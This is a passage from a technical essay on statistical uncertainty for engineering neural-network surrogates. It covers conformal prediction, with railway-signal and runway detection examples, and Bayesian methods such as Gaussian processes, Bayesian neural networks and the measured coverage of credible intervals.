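The largest of 59 values varies widely from sample to sample as a bound, because a single extreme run sets it. On average it covers 98.3% of the population. Engineers who can do 93 runs can use the second-largest value and still make the 95/95 claim, and with 124 they can use the third-largest. The resulting limit is usually tighter and varies less.

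Vovk shows that split conformal prediction amounts to applying Wilks's limits to the scores. The method ranks a model's errors instead of a simulation's outputs, then adds the resulting limit to a new prediction to form an interval. A regulator who already accepts 95/95 claims about reactor simulations needs no new statistics to accept a calibration-conditional claim about a neural network. It is harder to establish that the calibration cases are a random sample of the cases the network will be used on. Nuclear engineers draw inputs at random from distributions they have chosen, whereas the developers of a learned model often have to use whatever cases they have.

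### Why coverage at every input is impossible

A stress engineer would prefer a guarantee of 95% coverage for the specific load case being analysed. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can guarantee this coverage for every possible distribution and still give useful intervals.

To see why, suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input and gives a narrow interval at a load of exactly 1,000 newtons. Now suppose a second structure behaves identically except in a tiny range of loads around 1,000 newtons, where the true output is completely different, and that only one load case in a million falls in that range. A sample of 100 cases will miss the range 99.99% of the time, so engineers testing the second structure would almost always collect the same kind of data and calculate the same narrow interval, which would be wrong for that structure. The guarantee can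 hold for both structures only if the interval is wide enough to include the second structure's output too, and that output could have been anything.

By Vovk's theorem, the method must give an infinitely long interval at least 95% of the time at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. If the output has a limited range, like the fuselage network's scale from 0 to 5, the same argument shows that the average width must be at least 4.75. A method can satisfy the requirement without looking at the data by reporting the entire range 95% of the time and an empty set the other 5%.

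The impossibility arises because the guarantee must hold for every distribution, including very strange ones. Engineers can avoid it by assuming that outputs change smoothly with inputs, in which case coverage at each input approaches the target as data accumulate. In their review *Conformal Prediction*, Fontana, Zeni and Vantini (2020) mention another option, which is to postulate a probability distribution, as Bayesians do. Either assumption may be reasonable, but structures sometimes change behavior abruptly, for instance when a panel switches from one buckling pattern to another, and a smooth model will be most wrong there.

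Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of cases, whichever subgroup anyone later picks. A predictor that misses only 0.5% of all cases meets this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one subgroup with 10% of the cases, that subgroup has a miss rate of 5%. For normally distributed errors, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and the difference can be much greater for errors with heavier tails. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this crude solution.

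### Coverage by group

Engineers can guarantee coverage for separate groups of cases if they define the groups in advance. They rank the calibration scores separately within each group and give a new case the margin of its own group. The rank proof then applies within each group, so each has at least 95% coverage on average. Vovk's version allows the groups to depend on the training data but not on the calibration scores. Engineers who discover a troublesome region while examining their calibration errors should therefore collect fresh data before calibrating that region separately.

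Guaranteeing coverage within each group takes more data, because each group needs its own calibration set, with its own spread in coverage. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 cases.

Groups can be defined by the true output, even though it is unknown for a new case. The method tests each possible output against the calibration cases in that output's group and keeps the ones that pass. Vovk applied this to a spam filter, with a target error rate of 5% for each kind of message. Over eight runs with different random seeds, the error rate averaged 5.1% for legitimate email and 5.2% for spam. Individual runs varied from 3.7% to 6.9% for legitimate email and from 2.9% to 7.9% for spam. A similar division could give a separate guarantee for panels whose true reserve factor is below 1, the ones that matter most, if the calibration set contains enough of them.

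A case can belong to several groups at once, for example one for its stringer and one for its range of loads. Barber and colleagues calibrate each group with a small correction and then use the widest margin among the groups that contain the new case, which guarantees coverage in every group. The fuselage protocol instead takes the intersection, which keeps the narrowest limits.

Using the widest margins can make intervals very wide when there are many overlapping groups. One natural choice of groups is every ball-shaped neighborhood of similar inputs that holds at least a share $\delta$ of the cases. Barber and colleagues show that the intervals stay close to the narrowest this approach allows if the VC dimension, a measure of how varied a family of groups is, is small compared with $\delta n/\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. For balls in a space with 26 inputs, the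 VC dimension is 27. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 100,000 calibration cases, $\delta n/\log^2 n$ is only about 75. This comparison is rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but it suggests that local guarantees across all 26 inputs would need a very large calibration set.

### Railway signals

Two applications from transport show what engineers give up in practice to get the guarantee. In both, a network draws a box around an object in a camera image, and engineers enlarge the box so that it contains the whole object at a stated rate.

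Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, took 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines. They used 700 for calibration and 395 for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. When the network found a signal, its uncorrected box contained the whole signal only 10.6% of the time. Adding a fixed number of pixels to each side raised this to 92.1%, and adding a percentage of the box's width and height raised it to 89.4%. The 89.4% is slightly below the target, which is unsurprising for a single calibration set and a small test set. The percentage method enlarged the boxes to 2.26 times their original area.

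All four sides of a box have to be right, so the team gave each side a quarter of the permitted 10% miss rate. This rule, known as the Bonferroni correction, is safe but makes boxes larger than necessary because the sides often go wrong together. The same group's follow-up, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which used 3,414 images from 41 lines, improves on this by taking the largest of the four errors as a single score. For one network, DiffusionDet, coverage fell from 96% to 92%, closer to the 90% target, and the average growth in side length fell from 88% to 53%. The same method would suit the fuselage network, where the largest of six scaled errors could support one claim about all six reserve factors.

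These guarantees apply only to signals that the network detected. In the follow-up, YOLOv5m needed the smallest box enlargement of any network tested, about a third in side length after extra training on railway images. But it detected few signals, and those were the easy ones. The team then set a target that also counts missed signals, requiring the enlarged boxes to cover at least three quarters of the signals completely in 90% of images. To meet it, YOLOv5m's boxes had to become about 26 times as long on each side, and DiffusionDet's almost ten times. Two networks without the extra training could not meet the target with boxes of any size, because they detected nothing in too many images.

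A softer target made the boxes usable again. Conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction, replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a signal's area left uncovered. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the calibration set when the boxes grow by an amount $\lambda$. Engineers choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

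The extra term assumes the maximum loss for the new case and serves the same purpose as the $n+1$ in the ranking formula. With a limit of 10% on the average uncovered area, DiffusionDet's boxes grew by only 56% in side length. Because the limit applies to the average, the network can miss some signals completely if it covers others well. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the train uses the boxes.

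A third network, DETR, reached only 87% coverage against the image-level target of 90%, with 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing. If the images were independent, this shortfall would be a little over two standard deviations. But they came from only 41 videos, and images from the same line resemble one another, so they provided less information than the same number of independent images would. Andéol and colleagues kept at least five seconds between frames to limit this dependence, but images of two signals on the same foggy line are still not independent.

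### Runways

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image during landing. A network finds the runway and crops the image around it, then a later step locates the runway's corners. If the crop cuts off two of the four corners, the position estimate becomes unreliable.

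The team trained two networks on 11,546 synthetic images and used data from a separate set of 2,315 real and synthetic images for the conformal experiments. The networks scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which is based on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When the team also required the box to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to about 1%, because a box can overlap a runway almost perfectly and still miss a few pixels at one end.

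The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a target of 70% coverage. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess to the Bonferroni correction. The enlargement was small, with margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side and side lengths growing by 11% to 16%. The stricter score rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%, while the usual score fell by one to four points.

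At the 70% target, however, up to three crops in ten may cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing aid. Zouzou and colleagues report box sizes only for this target. A 99% target with the same correction would require 99.75% coverage on each side, and finite margins would then need at least 399 calibration images. The margins would come from the largest errors in the calibration set, so a few badly placed boxes could determine the size of every crop.

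## How a Bayesian model produces its predictive uncertainty

A Bayesian model produces a probability distribution for each new output, and engineers can read an interval at any probability level from that distribution. Conformal prediction instead adds an interval to a finished model and sets its width from the model's past errors.

Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown in the model, such as a network's weights. As before, Bayes' rule turns the prior $p(\theta)$ and the statistical model $p(D\mid\theta)$, also called the likelihood, into the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$. For a new input $x_*$, the posterior predictive distribution of the output $y_*$ is

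$$p(y_*\mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Each value of $\theta$ gives its own forecast, and the integral averages these forecasts, weighted by the posterior. Ordinary training keeps only one value of $\theta$, even though others fit the data almost as well.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, engineers use a network to predict the strength of a new type of panel. The parameter $\theta$ is the average percentage by which the network overstates that type's strength. Across earlier types, this average varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the engineers choose the prior $N(0, 1)$, where the second number is the variance. A small test on the new type gives an average overstatement of 3, with a standard error of 1.

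When the prior and the measurement error are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average, and each weight is one divided by a variance. Here both weights are 1:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1+1} = 0.5, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 3}{1+1} = 1.5.$$

The posterior is $N(1.5, 0.5)$, and the 95% credible interval is $1.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.11 to 2.89. To forecast the result of a second test of the same size, the engineers add that test's variance of 1 to the posterior variance of 0.5. The 95% predictive interval is $1.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{1.5}$, or −0.90 to 3.90.

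The test alone would give a confidence interval of 1.04 to 4.96. The prior halves the estimate and narrows the interval by about 30%. Under the prior, a test result at least this far from zero should happen only about 3% of the time, which is some reason to doubt that the new panel type resembles the old ones.

The credible interval doesn't widen to reflect this doubt, because the posterior variance is 0.5 whatever the test result. A result of 10 would give an interval of 3.61 to 6.39, centered on a value five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the measurement. Engineers therefore have to check separately whether the prior and the data conflict.

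### Noise and uncertainty about the model

The variance of 1.5 for the second test has two sources. Test results scatter even when $\theta$ is known, which contributes 1, and the engineers don't know $\theta$ exactly, which contributes 0.5. The general formula is the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(y_*) = \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(y_*\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[y_*\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{uncertainty about the model}}.$$

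Statisticians call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) calls them irreducible and reducible. After 100 tests of the new panel type, the variance of the next result would be about 1.01, almost all of it noise.

What counts as noise depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll is random only for a model that doesn't track the die's motion. Many engineering simulations contain no noise, since the same inputs always produce the same output. A surrogate of such a simulation still makes errors, because it cannot reproduce every detail. The NVIDIA study *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) includes a variance term for these errors and interprets it as model discrepancy. The term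 appears where noise would in the formula, but a better surrogate could reduce it.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), defines it by the property that the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

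$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the typical distance of the outputs from their average, and the length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far an input must move before the output can change much. The kernel assumes that the function is very smooth and varies equally fast everywhere, so abrupt changes in buckling pattern would violate these assumptions.

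Suppose that engineers have run a simulation once and that the output was 1 unit above average, with $\sigma_f = 1$. The process then predicts the following at other inputs:

| Distance from the run, in length-scales | Predicted output above average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

For $n$ runs with outputs $y$, let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the runs, $k_*$ the kernel values between the runs and the new input, and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise variance. The prediction and its variance are

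$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The predictive variance is the prior variance minus a second term, which is the reduction due to the runs. For a simulation without noise, the predictions pass exactly through the runs. The error bars widen in the gaps between runs, forming what Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls a "sausage" shape. Beyond the last run they widen further and then level off at the prior standard deviation. Gramacy attributes the popularity of Gaussian processes as surrogates for simulations largely to this behavior. Far from all the runs, however, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of $\sigma_f$.

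The outputs $y$ do not appear in the variance formula. As in the worked example, surprising results therefore don't widen the intervals unless they lead the analyst to change the kernel. This also lets engineers calculate, before paying for a new run, how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

Pronzato and Rendas (2023), in *Validation of Machine Learning Prediction Models*, apply the same property to test runs. Test runs placed in the gaps between training runs tend to fall where the surrogate's errors are largest, so a plain average overstates its overall error. They use a Gaussian process to weight the test errors, and found that the weights mattered more than the exact positions of the runs.

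Analysts usually choose the kernel settings that make the observed outputs most probable. Rasmussen and Williams show how much this choice matters, using data they generated with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length-scale at 0.3, the best-fitting noise was 0.00005, and the model fitted small irregularities as real changes in the function. With a length-scale of 3, the best-fitting noise was 0.89, and the model attributed most of the variation to noise. In this example the data clearly favored the correct length-scale, but a small set of runs may not.

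Gaussian processes can work with very few simulation runs. *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment* (Loeppky, Sacks and Welch, 2009) supports an informal rule of about ten runs per input, or 260 for a surrogate with 26 inputs. Harari and colleagues (2018) caution that this tends to be too few for complicated simulations or those with many inputs.

Computation limits how many runs a Gaussian process can use, because the amount needed grows with the cube of the number of runs. A thousand runs give a matrix with a million entries, and a million runs would give one with a trillion. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends Gaussian processes for computationally demanding simulators with up to about 1,000 runs, and suggests considering neural-network methods for larger datasets.

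### Bayesian neural networks

In a Bayesian neural network, the prior is a distribution over the weights, often a normal distribution centered on zero. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for thousands of weights, so analysts use approximations.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo** repeatedly proposes a change to the weights and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the visited settings a sample from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient version, uses the slope of the posterior to propose large changes that are still likely to be accepted. The sample becomes exact if the algorithm runs long enough. But each proposal takes several passes through the full dataset, which is too much computation for large networks, and a run of limited length may miss important regions of the posterior.

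To make a Laplace approximation, the analyst trains one network as usual and then fits a normal distribution around its weights, with a width set by how sharply the posterior falls away from them. This takes little computation, but it leaves out any other weight settings that fit equally well.

In **variational inference**, the analyst picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. A common version treats all the weights as independent. The true posterior is almost never in the family, so more computing time cannot remove the error. Haußmann and colleagues warn that credible intervals from such approximations may be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

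Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. In **Monte Carlo dropout**, the analyst leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 to 50 times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. According to *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2025), this approximates a form of variational inference under certain conditions. The method needs only one trained network, but the spread depends on how often units are switched off. A variant called concrete dropout learns that rate during training.

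To build a deep ensemble, the analyst trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much their predictions disagree. In Bayesian terms, this replaces the posterior with a few isolated points. Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one, and measuring their disagreement cannot reveal an error they all share.

Haußmann and colleagues compared several of these methods on a toy problem small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in which a network sorts points into two classes. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.066 for a single network, 0.052 for an ensemble of ten, and 0.032 for both variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference, an approximation that needs less computation, did as well as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, but the network had only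 three layers of 32 units, and the result may not hold for industrial models.

### What the analyst supplies and what follows

A Bayesian analysis needs a suitable prior and likelihood, and adequate computation. If any of these is wrong, the analyst still gets a posterior, which may show no sign of the error.

Engineers can judge a Gaussian-process prior by drawing random functions from it and checking whether any real structure could behave that way. They have no similar knowledge of what a neural network's weights should be, but they can draw random weights and inspect the resulting functions.

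Analysts often assume, when choosing the likelihood, that errors are independent and normally distributed. Both assumptions are doubtful for the fuselage network, whose errors didn't fit a normal curve across the whole range and may be similar on neighboring panels. If 100 load cases consisted of ten groups of ten, with identical errors within each group, treating all 100 errors as independent would understate the standard deviation of the average error by a factor of about three.

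If the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct, one benefit is coherent updating. If a second test of the new panel type gives an overstatement of 1, the posterior becomes $N(1.33, 0.33)$ whether the engineers enter the two results together or one at a time, in either order.

The analyst also gets a probability for the case at hand. In the earlier example of 100 load cases, the network overstated the reserve factor by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Assuming a flat prior and normal errors, if the network outputs 1.15, there is about a 10% probability that the true reserve factor is below 1.

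With such a distribution, engineers can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Rasmussen and Williams note that the loss may be asymmetric in safety-critical applications. Suppose the loss from overstating a reserve factor is 19 times the loss from understating it by the same amount. The best design value is then the one the true reserve factor has a 1 in 20 chance of falling below. For the output of 1.15, that value is 0.96, so the engineers would reinforce the panel. If the losses change, they can recalculate the value without retraining the network.

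Finally, the intervals have correct coverage on average over the prior. For every dataset, the credible interval $C(D)$ holds 95% of the posterior probability, so the average over all datasets is also 95%:

$$P(\theta\in C(D)) = \int P(\theta\in C(D)\mid D)\,p(D)\,dD = 0.95.$$

This probability is taken over both the draw of $\theta$ from the prior and the draw of the data. If a company tested many panel types whose true averages followed a $N(0,1)$ distribution, about 95% of its credible intervals would contain the true average. For one unusual panel type, intervals from repeated tests could contain the true average much less often.

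### Results on data like the training data

Tangsali and colleagues tested three of these methods on car aerodynamics. They trained networks on 3,252 car bodies of one style to predict air pressure and friction at each point of the surface, then tested them on 100 others of the same style. The first model replaced the network's final layer with approximate Gaussian processes and added a learned variance for leftover errors. The second used concrete dropout, with 20 passes per car, and the third was an ensemble of five networks.

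The team first measured the coverage of the raw 95% intervals. It then used another 100 cars to find the factors by which it had to increase the stated standard deviations to match the actual errors.

| Method | Raw coverage | Correction factors | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process model | 90.0% | 1.19 to 1.40 | 94.9% |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 3.62 to 5.01 | 94.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 68.1% | 2.61 to 3.44 | 95.4% |

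The Gaussian-process model did best before correction, but its posterior contributed little to that result. The posterior standard deviation was only about 9.6% of the total, so the posterior accounted for less than 1% of the variance. Nearly all the interval width came from the learned variance term, which the dropout and ensemble models lacked. The correction is a frequentist step that uses a calibration set, like the conformal methods described earlier but without their guarantee. It worked equally well for all three models. Coverage is measured over points on the car surface, so 95% coverage doesn't mean the intervals hold everywhere on 95% of the cars.

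Even the uncorrected uncertainties helped locate errors. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.73 for the Gaussian-process model, 0.56 for dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

Designers care more about a car's total drag than about the pressure at one point, and the uncertainty of the total depends on whether the errors at different points are correlated. Tangsali and colleagues calculated an ensemble's drag uncertainty for 300 cars of three body styles, first as if the errors were independent and then from each network's complete prediction. The second method gave standard deviations 15 to 22 times as large, whereas for dropout the two methods differed by only about 10%.

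Other engineering comparisons rank the methods differently. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained models on 85 simulated crashes of a bumper beam and tested them on five more, tracking one point on the beam. Intervals of two standard deviations contained the true position at 100% of time steps with dropout but at only 42.2% with an ensemble of ten networks, even though the ensemble's predictions were more accurate. The ensemble failed in two of the crashes because nearly all its networks agreed closely and were wrong in the same direction, so its narrow interval missed the true position about 95% of the time. Five crashes are too few to rank the methods.

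Grogan and colleagues trained models to imitate turbulence formulas with two inputs. On inputs like those in the training data, an exact Gaussian process had a typical error about one twentieth that of an ensemble of 40 networks, but the ensemble's uncertainties were the best calibrated.

Tangsali and colleagues also studied full car-body crashes, using 135 training runs that varied the thickness of 33 parts. They tested the models on seven held-out runs from the same design range, at 185 points where engineers measure how far the structure intrudes on the driver and passenger. After correction, coverage was 93.3% for the Gaussian-process model and 98.1% for dropout. In two of the seven runs, the structure's rebound dominated the motion. On those two runs, the Gaussian-process model's errors were 3.5 times as large as on the other five, but its predicted uncertainty was the same. Dropout's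 errors were 1.8 times as large, and its predicted uncertainty was 17% smaller.

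## How often credible intervals contain the truth

A 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over the prior. An authority that has to approve one panel type may care more about how often the interval would contain the true value for that type if engineers repeated the tests many times. That rate, called the interval's frequentist coverage, can be far from 95%.

### One panel type under repetition

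Take again the new panel type from the worked example. Its average overstatement $\theta$ has the prior $N(0,1)$, and a test gives a result $x$ with a standard error of 1. The 95% credible interval is $x/2 \pm 1.39$, so it contains $\theta$ exactly when

$$|x - 2\theta| \le 2.77.$$

If $\theta$ is 3, the result has to be at least 3.23. But results scatter around 3, so fewer than half of them are that high. The same calculation for other values of $\theta$ gives the following:

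| True average overstatement (%) | Credible interval covers it in | Confidence interval covers it in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% of tests | 95% of tests |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% |
| Average over the prior | 95% | 95% |

When $\theta$ is 3, nearly all the intervals that miss the true overstatement lie below it, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. These misses make the network look safer than it is.

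A Bayesian would reply that the 41% coverage describes a rare case. Under the prior, only about one panel type in 370 has an average overstatement of 3 or more in either direction. The engineers also know only the test result, not $\theta$, and if the prior is right, the credible interval correctly summarizes what that result implies. The confidence interval has the same coverage for every panel type, but it is 41% wider than the credible interval.

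A 95% credible interval contains the true average for 95% of panel types if the prior describes the types that engineers actually test. If the true averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 instead of the 1 that the prior assumes, coverage over all panel types falls to 78%. A company might also test a new type extensively because its design is unusual, in which case earlier types are a poor guide to it.

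### When the data outweigh the prior

More data reduce the problem. With $\theta$ still at 3, the credible interval's coverage rises from 41% after one test to 86% after ten and 94% after a hundred. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalizes this. For a large number $n$ of observations, the posterior is approximately normal:

$$\theta \mid D \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \frac{I(\theta_0)^{-1}}{n}\right).$$

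Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and $\theta_0$ is the true value. The Fisher information $I(\theta_0)$ measures how much information one observation provides about $\theta$. The prior no longer appears in the formula. Over repeated samples, $\hat\theta$ varies around $\theta_0$ with the same variance, so credible intervals and confidence intervals become almost identical.

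The usual version of the theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and that the model is correct, meaning that some value $\theta_0$ reproduces the process behind the data. It also assumes that the prior gives some probability to the neighborhood of $\theta_0$, that the likelihood is smooth, and that different parameter values lead to distinguishably different data.

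Neural networks violate several of these conditions. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, note that modern networks have at least about as many parameters as training examples, and often far more. The data then cannot outweigh the prior, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose one.

Even a network with plenty of data fails the last condition. Engineers could reorder the units in a layer of 32 in about $10^{35}$ ways without changing any prediction, so no amount of data can identify a single true set of weights. The fuselage network, which Lacasa and colleagues tested on about a million cases, may well have more data than weights, but the theorem still wouldn't apply to them.

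Changing the weights in many other directions leaves predictions on the training data unchanged but alters predictions elsewhere. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), analyzes these directions for a simplified, linear version of a network, in which the posterior along them is the same as the prior. The width of an interval far from the training data can therefore depend largely on a prior that the analyst chose for convenience.

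### When the model is wrong

Collecting more data does not correct a misspecified model. In the earlier example, load cases come in groups of ten, with identical errors within each group. An analyst who treats the cases as independent understates the standard deviation of the average error by a factor of about three, so the 95% credible interval for that average has a coverage of only 46%. With ten thousand cases grouped in the same way, the interval is narrower but still about three times too narrow, and its coverage is still 46%.

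In general, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real process. The posterior variance is approximately $H^{-1}/n$, where $H$ is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood. But over repeated samples, the estimate's variance is approximately $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$, where $J$ measures the actual variability of the log-likelihood's slope. When the model is correct, $H$ and $J$ are equal, so the two formulas agree. In the example of grouped load cases, $J$ is ten times $H$.

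A frequentist who makes the same false assumption gets the same bad interval. Frequentists usually correct this by estimating $J$ from the data or resampling whole groups. Bayesians usually build the groups into the model, which works if the analyst knows they exist.

According to Deliu and Liseo, the gap between stated and actual coverage can be especially large for nonlinear or high-dimensional models, and a strong prior makes it worse. They call interpreting such intervals probabilistically a form of misrepresentation when the intervals lack frequentist validity. This criticism is too harsh on an analyst who states the prior and the model openly, but it is a reasonable warning about a certification file that reports only the 95% level.

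### A simulation with 21 priors

Melev and Kauermann measured the effect of a bad prior in a linear regression with 20 parameters and only 30 observations. They drew the true parameters from a standard normal distribution and set the noise variance to 4. They fitted the model with 21 priors, each of which gave every parameter a variance of 2 and the same mean. The mean varied from prior to prior, from −10 to 10 in steps of 1. They counted how often the 90% prediction intervals contained the outputs of 300 new cases, and averaged over ten random seeds.

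The uncorrected intervals never reached 90% coverage. As the prior mean moved away from zero, coverage fell to about 50%. The intervals were equally wide for all 21 priors, so they showed no sign of the conflict between the prior and the data, as in the worked example.

The coverage shortfall for prior means near zero is probably an artifact. The prior centered on zero is slightly more spread out than the true parameters, and an exact calculation gives it about 91% coverage. Ten seeds and a numerical approximation could easily account for the difference. The fall to 50% is real, but it occurs only with an extreme prior. With a prior mean of 10, all 20 true parameters typically lie about seven prior standard deviations from that mean. An engineer who compared the prior's forecasts with the 30 observations would notice the mismatch.

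In a second simulation, Melev and Kauermann added a variable that affects the output but is missing from the analyst's model. When its coefficient was 1, the uncorrected intervals again contained the truth too rarely. When it was 3, even the intervals produced by their correction, which uses extra data to widen them, contained the truth less than 90% of the time.

The shortfall arises because the missing variable, which has a coefficient of 3, acts as additional noise. It raises the noise variance from 4 to 13, while the model still assumes 4. Even if unlimited data revealed the other 20 parameters exactly, the 90% intervals would cover only about 64% of new cases. Much of this shortfall comes from fixing the noise variance in advance. Bayesian analysts usually treat it as unknown, and with enough data they would estimate it at close to 13. Coverage would then return to about 90%, because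 this missing variable is independent of the others and normally distributed. A missing variable with a large effect in only a few load cases would be harder to correct for in this way.

### Is a posterior only a weighted ensemble?

Melev and Kauermann draw a more radical conclusion from the mathematics of Bayes' rule. The posterior is the distribution $p$ over models $f$ that minimizes

$$E_{f\sim p}\big[-\log p(D\mid f)\big] + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

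The first term is small when the models fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distance from the prior $\pi_0$. Nothing in this formula refers to uncertainty, so Melev and Kauermann regard the posterior as a set of weights for an ensemble of models. They take a 95% interval to mean only that 95% of the weighted models fall inside it, and they hold that one must use frequentist methods to test whether the interval is valid as a statement about the world.

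The formula is correct, but it doesn't support the whole conclusion. A distribution can be both the solution to an optimization problem and a conditional probability, just as the average of a set of numbers is also the value that minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. Melev and Kauermann themselves accept that Bayesian updating is probabilistic conditioning.

The prior determines whether the 95% means more than a share of posterior weight. In the panel example, the prior summarizes a record of earlier panel types, so the 95% is the rate at which the intervals contain the true value across such types. A normal prior on a network's weights rarely expresses anyone's knowledge of the structure. When it doesn't, the posterior follows correctly from assumptions that nobody holds, and "weighted ensemble" is a fair description of it. It is reasonable to require tests of the intervals in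 both cases.

### Measured coverage of Bayesian networks

An early systematic test came from Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*. They compared 95% intervals from several methods on nine standard regression datasets, using held-out cases similar to the training data. Averaged over the nine datasets, the results were:

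| Method | Coverage | Lowest and highest | Width in standard deviations of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94% | 90%, 96% | 2.2 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 89%, 99.9% | 1.9 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 91%, 98% | 1.6 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 63% | 39%, 92% | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 36%, 92% | 0.8 |

The figures for ensembles and dropout are low partly because, for these two methods, Kompa and colleagues took the middle 95% of the networks' predictions as the interval, which leaves out the noise in individual outcomes. The NVIDIA team's dropout and ensemble models for car aerodynamics had a similar gap.

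Kompa and colleagues also measured coverage on test data that differed from the training data. They used published predictions for images of handwritten digits, with each method giving a set of digits meant to contain the right one 95% of the time. Coverage exceeded 99% for all the methods on unaltered images, and was still at least 95% when the images were rotated by 15 degrees. Averaged over rotations of up to 180 degrees, it fell to 52% for the ensemble, 55% for dropout and 71% for variational inference. The variational sets grew from an average of 1.5 digits to almost five, reflecting greater uncertainty, but they were still too small to reach 95% coverage.

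Coverage also depends on the type of shift. When the test moved small color photographs sideways, coverage stayed between 92% and 98% for all methods. Kompa and colleagues still judged the methods "likely insufficient" for high-stakes uses where such shifts are probable.

More recent work tests TabPFN, a network trained in advance on many synthetic datasets so that it can approximate the posterior predictive distribution for a new table of data without a separate posterior calculation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) derives credible bands from how much TabPFN's predictions change as each data point arrives. It tests the 95% bands on simulated data with ten inputs, repeating each setting 50 times.

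| Simulated data | One point, 200 cases | Whole band, 200 cases | One point, 1,000 cases | Whole band, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Dependent | 90% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| Poisson (counts) | 87% | 48% | 98% | 96% |

With 1,000 cases, the bands reach their target coverage and mostly exceed it, which suggests they are wider than necessary. With 200 cases, which is closer to what engineers may have for one part of an aircraft, a band can miss part of the curve more than half the time. The bands are for the underlying probabilities, not new outcomes. Fortini and colleagues could measure the bands' coverage only because they had generated the data themselves.

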